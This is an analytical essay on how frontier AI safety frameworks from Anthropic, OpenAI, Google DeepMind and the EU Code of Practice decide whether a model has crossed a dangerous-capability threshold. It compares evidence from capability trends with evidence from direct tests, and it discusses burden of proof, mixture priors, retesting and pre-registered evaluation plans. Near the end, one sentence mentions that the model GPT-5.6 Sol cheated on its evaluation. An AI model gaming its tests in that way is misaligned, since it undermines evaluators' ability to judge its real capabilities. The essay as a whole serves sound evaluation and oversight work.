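|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The developer needs stronger safeguards unless the model is "sufficiently far away" from the threshold | Anthropic also considered how abilities changed during training |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No stated default; two senior staff judge the overall risk | An expected doubling in the pace of progress can help to meet the AI research threshold |
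| OpenAI | An internal safety group can ask for deeper research | A forecast can bring a model under the framework early |
| Google DeepMind | An alert set below the dangerous level leads to a closer look | Fast progress can justify changing the alert level or testing more often |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers leave a safety margin for weak tests and later improvements | Developers may consider general trends and have to estimate when they will reach the next risk tier |

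Where these rules mention forecasts, it is mostly as a reason to take precautions earlier. Developers can also take reassuring trends into account, but this is less visible because it falls under a general permission to consider all the evidence. OpenAI, for example, bases its determinations on "holistic judgment" as well as test scores.

OpenAI's framework applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. If a model seems likely to cross such a threshold, the company starts work on safeguards before it makes a formal determination. It also treats test scores as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

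A footnote adds a presumption in the developer's favour. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already found to be below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. This makes sense for a compressed copy but is riskier for fine-tuning, since extra training can add new abilities.

When automated tests leave the answer open, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for "deep dive" research, such as expert trials. The framework's listed options don't cover what to do if that research is also inconclusive. With Astra, OpenAI applied a lower standard to precautions than to the determination. It gave "preliminary evidence" as a reason to strengthen its safeguards, but made the Critical designation only after gathering more. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according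 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The EU Code lets developers do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Developers first have to show this with evidence, such as benchmark scores no higher than the earlier model's and no known design difference that would raise the risk.

### Anthropic's move away from rule-outs

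Under version 2.2, an unclear result counted against Anthropic, which is why it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. But version 2.2 put no number on "sufficiently far away", so it didn't specify how strong the proof had to be.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, the company's AI research threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that ability, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached them. Anthropic still ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold, relying mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Some of those employees thought the model would cross it with powerful enough tools.

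thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that the survey had asked whether the model was more than 50% likely to meet the threshold. In his view, even a 10% chance should bring in the stronger safeguards, because the developer has to rule the threshold out and not just find it unlikely. Under the earlier cost rule, a 10% cutoff fits a miss that is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so he was not asking for anything extreme. He also quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, who thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt to development. thezvi himself thought the release was correct, though he expected the process to fail on a later model.

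The policy in force that February required much less than a halt when a model crossed the AI research threshold. It required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic declared that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still did most of what crossing it would have required. It prepared a report to that standard so that its compliance would not depend on a subjective judgment.

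The biological determination is harder to defend in this way. Anthropic admitted that the determination was less clear than the company would have liked and that substantial uncertainty remained. It still judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the higher biological threshold. Crossing it would have called for safeguards beyond ASL-3.

Under Version 3, Anthropic still states whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it must now also judge the overall risk after counting its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first under the new version, explains that the company may put less effort into determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. For example, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological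 weapons, but it applied strong filters and access controls regardless. This is a sensible response to inconclusive evidence because the company would take the same precautions either way.

The approach is weaker when the safeguards are not ready and the company has to rely on judging the model's capability. Anthropic judged, with hesitation, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the AI research threshold. That judgment depended on attributing the model's above-trend gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research. In the card, Anthropic calls the trend evidence "highly noisy and backward-looking". Version 2.2 would have required stronger safeguards once confidence fell far enough, but the sections of version 3.4 on thresholds and risk reports set no such point.

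Anthropic also had to interpret its own threshold for novel weapons. Read literally, the threshold covered any model that gave expert teams significant help, and Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already did so by making people more productive. It instead asked whether the model gave the kind of help a team would get from continuous access to a world-leading expert. That is a reasonable reading of the threshold's purpose, and the company later revised the wording, but a party with a burden of proof doesn't normally get to decide what it has to prove.

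### Right, but not shown

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level AI researcher, and that AI research was an early proxy for automation in other fields. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

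METR found problems at every step. The lowest answer staff could give to the survey's key question was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so the results would have been the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or 1%. Five people initially gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It recommended adding a "very unlikely" answer, defined as below 1%, or letting staff give any percentage.

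METR thought AI research was probably an early proxy for other fields, but the report gave no argument for this. The danger could also arrive before the threshold was reached. AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously.

METR concluded from outside evidence that the risk was very low. It had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. METR sent Anthropic its finished review in late April, more than two months after the release. The evidence from public use could not have supported the decision to release the model, since the release produced it. That evidence would also be a poor guide to dangers that people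 can keep secret.

Greenblatt had taken a similar view of the system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. He broadly agreed that the model was below the thresholds, but would have been much less sure if he had seen only the card. He was partly assuming continuity with earlier models, including that Opus 4.5 was not a big increase in scale. He also relied on METR's time horizons and on assumptions about how Anthropic had run its tests. He complained that the model could pass the staff survey if a majority thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job. He argued that if a quarter thought it could, the model would still pass, even though their answers would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

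METR and Greenblatt were both right to use everything they knew, as METR did again when it considered the long-run trend in judging GPT-5.6 Sol. People who want to know whether a model is dangerous should not ignore good evidence just because the developer failed to supply it. But the developer has not met its burden if readers have to supply the missing evidence themselves. Anthropic knew whether Opus 4.5 was a big increase in scale and could have offered evidence about this, while Greenblatt had to make an assumption.

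Asking the developer to show that its conclusion is right, even when it is, is a way to find out whether its method would also clear a model that had crossed the threshold, before such a model arrives. A weak method does little damage while every model is below the threshold, because it gives the right answer each time. But if it would also clear a model above the threshold, those right answers are no reason to trust it with the next model.

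### Would the evidence have been different?

Philosophers of law have long argued over the difference between what is probable and what someone has proved. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagined a woman who crashes while avoiding a cab that is weaving across the road at night. Six in ten of the cabs out that night belonged to Red Cab, one of the town's two cab companies. The probability that Red Cab was responsible is therefore 60%, which would be enough for a civil claim if only probability mattered. Yet most people feel that a court should not find against the company on those figures alone. They would be much more willing to rely on a witness who saw a red cab.

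Thomson thought the figures lacked a suitable causal connection to the accident. If a red cab was there, its colour led the witness to report red, but the crash did not affect the size of Red Cab's fleet. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explained the difference through *sensitivity* in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence for a conclusion is sensitive if people would probably not have had it if the conclusion were false. Had a green cab caused the crash, the witness would probably have reported green, but Red Cab would still have owned six cabs in ten.

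A forecast drawn only from earlier models has the same weakness as the fleet figures, because it would have been identical even if the new model had jumped far above the trend. A capability test is different, because such a model would probably have scored higher on it. Anthropic's slope-ratio test also avoids this particular objection, since it includes the new model's own score.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher defended sensitive evidence mainly by its effect on incentives, and they did not think courts should accept more mistakes just to have it. If courts punished people because of the crime rate where they lived, each resident would have less reason to obey the law, since one person's conduct barely changes the rate.

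This argument applies well to AI. If a developer makes its training run ten times as large as planned, a jump in capability becomes more likely, but a forecast based on earlier models' release dates and scores does not change. If evaluators cleared models based on that forecast, the developer would face no extra scrutiny for taking the larger risk. It would also have little reason to look for a jump, because finding one could only count against it.

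### The reply that all evidence is statistical

A common reply is that witnesses are statistical evidence too. People trust a witness because witnesses with normal eyesight, in similar light, are usually right. Courts also accept DNA matches, whose value depends on how common a genetic profile is. Likewise, a benchmark score is informative only if the link between other models' scores and their real ability also holds for the new model.

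The reply is correct, and it means that sensitivity is a matter of degree. One can measure it by asking how often a dangerous model would have produced the same reassuring result:

| Reassuring evidence | Chance of the same evidence if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| A forecast from earlier models | 100% |
| No harmful output in 100 prompts, when a dangerous model produces one on 1% of prompts | 37% |
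| A reading of −2 or lower from a model at +0.5, with a standard error of 3 doublings | 20% |
| The same reading, with a standard error of 1.5 doublings | 5% |

A weak test therefore has some of the same fault as a forecast, and it isn't good proof just because it is a test. The test in the second row, based on Kaur's red-team figures, is fairly poor evidence for ruling out a capability, even though evaluators ran it on the model itself.

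Excluding the trend altogether would also increase the total harm from mistakes when jumps are rare, as the earlier comparison of priors showed. A court may accept extra mistakes because it thinks judging people by statistics wrongs them, but an evaluator needs a different reason to accept them.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

Fairness is a poor reason to reject trend-based evidence here. In Thomson's case, the statistics count against a company that may have done nothing wrong, whereas a reassuring trend favours the company being evaluated, and a mistake would mostly harm outsiders. A developer might more plausibly complain if evaluators restricted its model because a rival's had jumped in capability. But restricting a model is not a punishment, and people accept many precautions based on group statistics, such as charging young drivers more for insurance before they have had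 any accidents.

Courts also have to reach a verdict on the evidence they have, whereas an evaluator can often run another test. If the only evidence that a model is safe would have been the same for a dangerous one, the natural response is to look for better evidence before deciding.

The most important difference is that a capability trend is more closely connected to the new model than a fleet is to a crash. More computing power and better training methods drove the trend, and they also determine what the new model can do. If a developer shows that it used about as much computing power as the trend implies, with similar data and methods, the forecast becomes evidence about this particular model. A developer that trained on a far larger scale could not show this.

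This is why Greenblatt's assumption about scale mattered so much, and why the EU Code requires evidence that a "similarly safe" model has no significant differences. Even with such evidence, a forecast is less sensitive than a good test, because a model can gain unexpected abilities without any obvious change in how its developer made it, and the developer may not recognise which small change in its methods was important.

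Given this comparison, an evaluator can use a trend to estimate how likely a jump in capability is, but the developer should not be able to use it in place of evidence about its own model.

### Placing the burden

The developer should have to produce the evidence, because it can do so most easily and often nobody else can. Under version 3.4, though, outsiders do not automatically get to check that evidence. Anthropic has to obtain a full external review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and its public report leaves out important information. If it wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the requirement does not apply. Anthropic's oversight trust can still ask for a review, and METR reviewed the February report even though Anthropic had not declared the threshold crossed. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review, but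 it did not, and it removed nothing from the text.

Which side should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, and how strong the proof must be, depends on the consequences of losing. A developer should accept a good filter unless it can show that the model doesn't need one, but inconclusive evidence is a weak reason to halt training for long.

Critics of a strict burden can object that nobody can prove a negative, so every model might end up counting as having crossed the threshold. This need not stop all development, because the developer could instead try to show that its safeguards are good enough for a model that has crossed it. Both large developers are moving in this direction. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a safety review before a model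 moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The developer would bear the burden of proof before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous.

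Somebody would still have to measure when a model was about to pass the limit. OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous with no change in its perplexity. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

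A safety case doesn't remove uncertainty either. Testers may fail to get past a filter because it is strong or because they didn't try hard enough, and if the evidence can't settle which, the decision still has to go against one side. OpenAI's 2025 framework is fairly strict on this point, as its Safety Advisory Group recommends deployment when it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient. But the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations.

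At Anthropic, the chief executive and the staff member who oversees its policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the oversight trust must also approve it if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers. Version 3.4 of the policy recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, ideally to outside bodies with the power to reject it. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused and the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a reason to impose the same burden on every developer, but it does not change how much proof a dangerous capability requires.

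## Decision rules that limit what a trend can settle

A trend shouldn't clear a model without evidence about the model itself, but evaluators who still want to use the trend need a rule for how much it counts. In the worked example, the trend puts the model two doublings below the threshold (with a standard deviation of 1), and the test puts it half a doubling above (with a standard error of 1.5). Using the trend in full gives a 7% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, which is below the action cutoff of 9.1%. Ignoring the trend gives 63%. Several rules lie between these two.

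### A prior that allows for trend breaks

A mixture prior combines two forecasts. Suppose evaluators think there is a 90% chance that the new model follows the trend and a 10% chance that it breaks from it. They use the ordinary trend prior if the model follows the trend. If it doesn't, they have little idea where it will land, so they use a wide bell curve centred on the threshold, with a standard deviation of 2 doublings. This allows for larger jumps than the fixed break of 1.5 doublings used earlier.

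The test result then changes the chance of a break as well as the estimate of capability. Let w be the chance of a break before the test, and let f_break(x) and f_trend(x) be the probability densities of the reading x with and without a break. After the test, the chance of a break is

w′ = w f_break(x) / (w f_break(x) + (1 − w) f_trend(x))

Each f is a bell curve whose variance is the prior's variance plus the test's. If the model follows the trend, the variance is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, and a reading of +0.5 is 1.39 standard deviations from the forecast. If the model breaks from the trend, the variance is 4 + 2.25 = 6.25, and the reading is 0.2 standard deviations from the centre. The densities are 0.085 and 0.156, so the reading is 1.85 times as likely after a break. That raises the chance of a break from 10% to 17%.

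Given this reading, a model on the trend has a 7% chance of having crossed the threshold, and a model that breaks from the trend has a 61% chance. The weighted average is 0.83 × 7% + 0.17 × 61%, or about 16%, which is high enough for a determination of "crossed".

The more surprising a reading is, the less the trend affects the estimate. A reading of +3 raises the chance of a break to 65% and the chance that the model has crossed to 71%, compared with 29% under the plain trend prior. A reading of −2, exactly what the trend predicted, lowers the chance of a break to about 5%.

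With the mixture prior, evaluators declare the threshold crossed when a reading is above −0.18. They raise false alarms for 11% of models at −2 and miss 32% of models at +0.5. If 5 models in 100 break from the trend and land at +0.5, and a miss counts as 10 false alarms, the total loss is about 27, compared with 33 for the plain trend and 50 for the flat prior. The mixture has a lower loss than both when about 3% to 12% of models break from the trend.

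The method comes from clinical trials, where statisticians sometimes reuse data from untreated patients in earlier trials so that a new trial needs fewer people. This can mislead them if the new patients differ from the old ones, so *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) adds a vague component to the prior built from the old data. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the same updating formula and shows that when the old and new data conflict severely, the weight on the vague component approaches 1 and the old data have little influence.

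A developer could game a mixture prior through its settings, most obviously by claiming that breaks are very rare. In the example, any break chance above 2.2% leads to "crossed", so to avoid that result the developer would have to claim that fewer than one model in 45 is a break. The record of past models is too short to disprove that claim.

It could also make the break part *vaguer*. This can make the determination less cautious, even though admitting near-total ignorance about where a break would land sounds cautious. A curve that covers an enormous range makes any particular reading unlikely, so the test result counts in favour of the trend. With a standard deviation of 20 doublings instead of 2, the chance that the model has crossed falls from 16% to 8%, and the answer becomes "not crossed". Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. For this reason, Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues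 (2024) warn in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* against making the vague part too vague. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) adds that the weight on each part means little unless statisticians choose it together with the vague part's variance.

The centre of the break part also matters. Weru and colleagues found that in a single-group trial, centring a normal vague part on the old data's average can raise the false-positive rate to 100%, while centring it on the border of "no effect" limits the rate. A false positive in that setting means wrongly accepting the drug company's claim, so the equivalent here is a miss. The same thing happens in the worked example if the forecast is badly wrong. The table gives the share of models at +0.5 that evaluators would miss.

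| Centre of the break part | Trend forecast of −2 (10 hours) | Trend forecast of −6 (38 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | 32% | 7% |
| The trend forecast | 45% | 67% |

A forecast that is far off loses most of its influence when the break part of the prior is centred on the threshold, but the error affects both parts of the prior when the break part is centred on the forecast.

METR and Anthropic have not published explicit priors for their determinations, so neither has used a mixture in this formal sense. METR came close when it warned that its projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assumed no exceptional breakthrough. METR could have turned this warning into a mixture prior by giving a probability for such a breakthrough and a range for its size.

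Evaluators who try this should explain how they chose the break chance. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* notes that the weights in a mixture are in principle beliefs, but that statisticians often choose them to get good error rates. If an evaluator raises the break chance only to avoid missing a dangerous capability, also lowering the cutoff would count the same caution twice.

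### Letting the trend raise the estimate but never lower it

Under a one-way rule, evaluators calculate the probability with and without the trend and act on the higher figure, which is 63% in the worked example. When the trend is this far below the threshold, the rule makes the same decisions as the flat prior, including false alarms for 50% of models at −2.

The rule has a larger effect when the trend is alarming but the test result is not. In the earlier case, where the trend is at +1 and the test is at −2.5, evaluators act on 46% instead of 5%. The rule therefore guards against a test that reads too low, and a reassuring trend can never hide a jump.

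Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) argue in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that evaluators who anchor on past estimates may recognise a sudden acceleration much later than they should, even if those estimates were accurate until then. Their argument is a reason to distrust reassuring trends in particular.

But the one-way rule takes the higher of two probabilities, and the result is not a probability that a model has crossed the threshold. If the trend prior were exactly right, 2.3% of models would have crossed it, while the rule's figures would average about 20%. Evaluators would have to present the one-way rule as a rule for action and keep a separate, honest forecast for checking their record.

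The rule's false alarms come mostly from the noisy test. If the standard error were 0.5 doublings, false alarms for models at −2 would fall from 50% to under 1%, and evaluators would miss only 1% of models at +0.5. As with the pessimistic prior, a developer with a harmless model gains from better testing. A developer with a dangerous model has more to gain from weak elicitation, because a low score clears the model unless the trend is alarming. That developer would also prefer a slow trend, since a fast one can only count against it.

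A softer version limits how far the trend can lower the estimate. The test alone puts the odds of crossing at 1.7 to 1, and the trend cuts them by a factor of 23. If evaluators allow at most a tenfold cut, the probability of crossing is 15% and the answer is "crossed". When a miss is treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm, this limit means the trend can't clear a model that the test puts above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is 9% and the miss rate is 37%, close to the mixture prior's results, and the rule is much easier to explain.

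None of the developers' frameworks compared earlier contains a one-way rule, under which a trend could increase caution but not reduce it. Under OpenAI's framework, a forecast can bring precautions forward, but a reassuring trend can also count.

### Testing again

A second test lets evaluators settle the matter without arguing about the prior. If it is independent of the first and also reads +0.5, the two tests have a combined precision of 0.889. With the trend counted in full, the posterior mean rises to −0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.73, and the probability of crossing rises from 7% to 13%, which is enough to change the answer to "crossed".

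Evaluators can calculate the value of the second test before running it. Any second reading above −0.13, or about 37 hours, would reverse the "not crossed" determination. Under the trend prior, such a reading has about a 26% chance. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, clearing the model after one test has an expected loss of 10 × 7%, or 0.70. If evaluators wait for the second reading and then choose the option with the lower expected loss, the average loss falls to 0.48. The test is therefore worth up to 0.22, or about a fifth of the harm of a false alarm. A more accurate second test, with a standard error of 0.5, would be worth 0.50.

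For a team using the flat prior, a second test of the original kind has less than a 4% chance of changing the answer, so it is worth very little. Another test is most valuable when the probability is near the cutoff and a mistake would have serious consequences. Bova and colleagues reach a similar view about a scenario where new tests suddenly show several dangerous capabilities growing much faster. They call new information extremely valuable in that case, because the results may mark a turning point or show that earlier tests had missed something.

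Their mathematical model also suggests that the second test should be harder, not another test at a level the system has already passed. The model ranks tests by the severity of the danger they can detect, and takes the highest level detected as the estimate of how dangerous a system is. In one example, a weak set of tests that covers all levels evenly misses a threshold crossing less than 10% of the time. If the tests are sparser just above the threshold, the miss rate rises to 40%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the model assumes that tests never give false positives.

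Repeating the same test adds little if the same flaw affects every run. Suppose four fifths of the test's error variance comes from flaws that recur, such as wrong estimates of how long the tasks take people. A second reading of +0.5 then raises the probability only from 7.0% to 7.6%. Even if evaluators ran the test a thousand times and always got +0.5, the probability would level off at 8.4%, still below the cutoff. The trend may share some of those flaws. A useful retest needs different tasks, preferably from different people.

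Developers could abuse retesting by stopping when they get a result they like. If a developer can run two tests and submit only the lower reading, the plain trend prior's miss rate for models at +0.5 rises from 60% to 84%. Counting every reading prevents this, but developers can still choose when to retest. Bova and colleagues describe how a team facing a deadline may dismiss a warning as a false positive and then design new tests to justify the dismissal. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance what will trigger a retest, and the triggers should include suspiciously low scores.

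OpenAI did further testing of this kind on Astra before designating it Critical.

### Safeguards with a deadline

A second test is of limited use if the developer releases the model while waiting for the result. Provisional safeguards prevent harm in the meantime, but someone has to decide how long they should last.

Suppose each month of safeguards on a harmless model causes a fifth of the loss from a full false alarm, the safeguards prevent all the harm of a miss while they last, and a miss would be irreversible. In the worked example, waiting a month adds an average loss of 0.19. Together with the expected loss of 0.48 after the second test, the total is about 0.66, slightly better than the 0.70 from clearing the model at once. A two-month wait raises the total to 0.85, which is worse. The longest worthwhile wait is about five weeks, before counting the cost of the test itself. For the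 more accurate test, it is nearly 12 weeks. The deadline should therefore depend on how informative the planned test is.

Evaluators also need to say what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. If the safeguards lapse, the developer gains by delaying the test, but if they stay until somebody rules out the danger, they may become permanent. A reasonable compromise is to keep them if the developer hasn't run the test, and to require a fresh determination if it has and the result is still unclear. Evaluators could then keep a good filter, but they should end a halt to training unless they give new reasons for it.

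OpenAI took precautions for Astra before the formal determination. This is the closest real case, but OpenAI's framework set no rule for an inconclusive retest. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were provisional only in that the company could lift them later.

Bova and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to scale up in smaller steps when past systems turned out more dangerous than they first seemed and new ones are close to a threshold. This broader measure would give testers more time.

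### Fixing the choices before the test

All these rules have settings that somebody could adjust after seeing the result. Drug regulators face the same problem. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, including ones that borrow data from earlier studies. Healthcare Economist's *How does FDA recommend using Bayesian Statistics to inform Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2026) summarises the guidance as saying that drug companies should specify their priors, success criteria and simulations in advance, and be open about how they constructed the prior.

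For an AI model, the evaluators would record the period used to fit the trend, the trend's spread, the chance of a break, the scoring rules and the cutoff before anyone runs the test. Changing only the period, so that METR's faster doubling time replaces its slower one, moves the example's forecast to −0.9. This cuts misses among models at +0.5 from 60% to 8% but raises false alarms among models at −2 from 3% to 39%. A developer that chooses the period after seeing the score can use the slower trend whenever it needs a lower probability.

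A developer that commits in advance can still choose the slower trend. But if it has to publish simulations of how often its rule would miss a model that had jumped to +0.5, critics can object to a 60% miss rate before there is a result. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes a way to set the mixture weight at the design stage so that the false-positive rate stays under a chosen maximum. Evaluators could cap the miss rate in the same way.

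Plans can also fail. Someone writing a plan for GPT-5.6 Sol probably would not have foreseen exactly how it would cheat. Evaluators should be able to depart from a plan when this happens, provided they publish the results under both the original and revised plans. Bova and colleagues suggest registering the tests along with the results to expect if current estimates of danger are accurate and the results to expect if they are biased. That would make it harder to explain away a surprising result afterwards.

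Developers' published thresholds fall far short of this. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the industry's cyber thresholds and found that they generally gave no explicit probabilities and relied on yes-or-no cutoffs and vague words such as "meaningful". An early version of OpenAI's framework did include a figure, suggesting that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations. OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

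One proposal is to use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with a probability attached to each possible state. In the proposal's phishing example, the variables include an AI model's command of language, how credible a fraudulent message looks and how often defences detect it. New evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the others. Evaluators can also vary one input at a time to see how much it affects the result. If the capability trend were one of the inputs, they could show how much the conclusion depended on it.

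Jackson and colleagues don't set a numerical cutoff, because they think society, not statistics, should decide what level of risk is intolerable. They acknowledge that the data are scarce, that experts disagree, and that someone has to keep reviewing the network's structure. A large network would have many more settings to adjust than a trend line, so committing to them in advance would matter even more.

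### Reporting the result with and without the trend

The simplest safeguard is to publish both probabilities. If they fall on the same side of the cutoff, the trend didn't change the determination, so there is no need to argue about the trend. If they fall on opposite sides, as 7% and 63% do, readers can see that the "not crossed" determination depends on it.

With the worked example's noisy test, the two figures would disagree for 47% of models at −2 and 55% of models at +0.5. Evaluators could respond to a disagreement with provisional safeguards and a second test on different tasks, then decide the disputed cases on the second result alone, with a flat prior. If the second test had a standard error of 0.5, the false alarm rate for models at −2 would be about 3%, and the miss rate for models at +0.5 about 5%. With 5 breaks in 100 models, the total loss would be about 14, roughly half the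 loss from using the mixture prior after one test. That total includes a month of safeguards for each disputed harmless model.

If the second test were as noisy as the first, the total would be about 38, and evaluators would do better to use the mixture prior and skip the retest. The procedure therefore suits software and some cyber capabilities better than biological weapons, where a less noisy test may require a long laboratory trial.

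Reporting probabilities with and without the trend only works if the second figure leaves the trend out entirely. An evaluator who uses the trend to decide which scores to believe, as METR partly did with GPT-5.6 Sol, could report a test result that already reflects it. METR partly guarded against this by publishing an estimate under each scoring rule, but it did not give probabilities of crossing the threshold with and without the trend. METR has also proposed a way for developers to work with it to produce and share evidence about AI development inside their companies, and that evidence could include both probabilities.
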